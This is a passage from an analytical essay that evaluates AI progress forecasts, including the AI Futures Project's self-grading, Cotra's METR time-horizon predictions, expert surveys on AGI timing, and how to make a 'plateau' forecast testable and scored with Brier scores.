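The group estimated that progress on these numbers was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, based on an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with the group's model or its published graph, which differed because the graph contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of what the model had implied but a third slower than the graph showed.

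The group's qualitative forecasts were more accurate than its numerical ones. It expected agents to be impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, but still useful enough for many companies to adopt, which describes 2025 well.

The group graded its own forecast and could have chosen a flattering average, but it put the less flattering figure in its summary. A greater limitation is that the grades cover only 2025, while the scenario's extraordinary claims are about 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's speed, its year of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computation and staff to slow, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

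It also listed markers to look for by the end of 2026. One was that models would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80 percent success. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about one working week with 50 percent success, and the task length at 80 percent success must be shorter, so progress on this marker is well behind. Another was that AI would be making the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast, and here the world may be ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips, so they count it as five months ahead of the scenario.

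In the scenario, agents become able to do longer jobs and give more help to research at the same time. If both measurements are right, AI can speed up research a lot while still needing frequent help with long jobs, so neither ability is a reliable guide to the other. Naam criticizes the scenario but says that such forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

### Forecasters who gave probabilities

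In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams recounts that an AI system did so in July 2025. A single miss like this doesn't prove that someone is a bad forecaster, because about 2 of every 100 events to which a good forecaster gives a 2.3 percent chance should happen. Still, the superforecasters' general skill at forecasting did not keep them from treating an achievement three years away as nearly impossible.

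Williams contrasts them with Kokotajlo, whose 2021 blog post about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Astral Codex Ten lists its errors, which include predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came and expecting American limits on chip exports two years later than they happened. The post is impressive because he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this post is famous because it turned out well, while few readers look for the ones that failed.

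Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions that 421 people made for a survey by the website AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, they expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. These errors are some evidence against the view that benchmark scores always improve faster than usefulness, though sales are only a rough measure of usefulness.

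Two other records show that a count of correct forecasts means little on its own. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the forecasts seemed when they were made. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) reviews a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. Usefully, it also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

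#### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, shortly before she joined METR, Ajeya Cotra forecast the best model's 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The horizon was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. She suspected that progress had sped up and chose 24 hours as her median, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

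Less than two months later she withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Against METR's November figure of about 40 hours, or a working week, Cotra's January forecast looks too low, but only just outside the range she had considered likely. Her correction looks too high, and by a wider margin. This could still change, because METR had changed its tasks by November, the estimate covers only public models, and the year has a month left. Cotra deserved the praise for admitting her mistake so quickly, but her first forecast may turn out to be the better one. The surprising February result was weaker evidence of a new pace than it seemed, because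 the test was running out of hard tasks.

### What experts expect

In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The sample was 475 AI researchers, most of them academics. Wilkins reported that the respondents considered AGI a "very unlikely" outcome of the current approach, but the 76 percent also includes those who thought it was only unlikely.

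The survey question does not specify a date or level of usefulness, so a researcher who expects one new idea to produce AGI in 2029 would give the same answer as one who never expects AGI. It also does not define current approaches. Someone who took the term to mean pretraining alone could have answered "unlikely" in early 2025 without being surprised by anything reinforcement learning achieved afterwards. The survey is therefore good evidence that doubts about scaling are common among researchers, but it tells us almost nothing about when progress will slow.

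In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and that of a group of superforecasters was 2047. The typical expert therefore gives it roughly a 40 percent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

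The AI Futures Project now expects something similar within about a year, though its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier work had. The group counts coding as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By April 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted that nobody knows what time horizon the milestone requires, or whether any finite one would be enough.

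METR's study of Anthropic then changed their minds abruptly. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced that all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress down much. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030 and is now 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher, including these:

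| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in models' judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only results that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

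These methods agree fairly well, but they are less independent than the table suggests, because they all rely on METR's heavily redacted study or on what companies and their staff report about themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

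The speed-up also surprised the people who now extrapolate from it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given it less than a 4 percent chance. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster whose model gave so little chance to something that then seems to happen should revise his dates, but also trust the model less. Mowshowitz, who had expected a speed-up, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

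Different definitions can't explain the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave the earlier date even though its standard for automating white-collar work is harder to meet, requiring AI to beat top experts at virtually everything. The institute's panel answered before METR's study came out, which may account for part of the gap, but probably few of its members would have moved their median by two decades because of one report. The two groups mostly disagree about whether AI that speeds up AI research will soon be good at everything else.

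### Why nobody can score a "wall"

Marcus had warned of a wall before his 2022 essay. In 2018, he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. He later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. If so, neither GPT-4 nor the Riemann proof counts against his claim, and only AGI could. If he meant that models would soon stop improving much, he was wrong within about a year. The essay supports both readings because it gives no date and doesn't say how much improvement would show that there was no wall.

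Forecasts of disaster can also be too vague to test. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there is "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months that kills very large numbers of people or brings down the government. He gave no probability, so if no such catastrophe has happened by the end of May 2027, a critic can say he was wrong and he can fairly reply that he never said it was likely.

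Others can score a forecast of a plateau if it includes a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability. A forecaster could write, "On 31 December 2027, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be below 177. I give this a 70 percent chance." The best score was 167 in September 2026. It would reach about 187 by the end of 2027 at the recent pace of about 15 points a year, and 177 at half that pace, so this forecast defines a plateau as progress at less than half the recent pace. The forecaster should also list the conditions that would void the forecast. If the leading companies agree to slow down, as Amodei wants, the score might stay below 177 for reasons unrelated to the limits of scaling.

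Forecasters often mark such claims with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an optimist gives the same event a 10 percent chance:

| | Doubter, who said 70% | Optimist, who said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The best score is below 177 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| The best score is 177 or higher | 0.49 | 0.01 |

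The doubter loses less by being wrong than the optimist would, because she was less sure. One result isn't enough to tell which of them is the better forecaster, but their average scores over twenty or thirty forecasts on different questions would start to be informative.

Many doubters would refuse this bet because they think the index doesn't measure the abilities that models lack, but they can choose another measure. Someone who worries about reliability could predict that OpenAI's agents will still need help with more than half of the code that runs finished models for users, a job they now finish alone 25 percent of the time. The programmer at the insurance firm could use her employer's list of 100 routine tasks. The best model can do 40 of them today, and she could predict that next year's best will do fewer than 50. To check, she would only have to try the new model on the same list.
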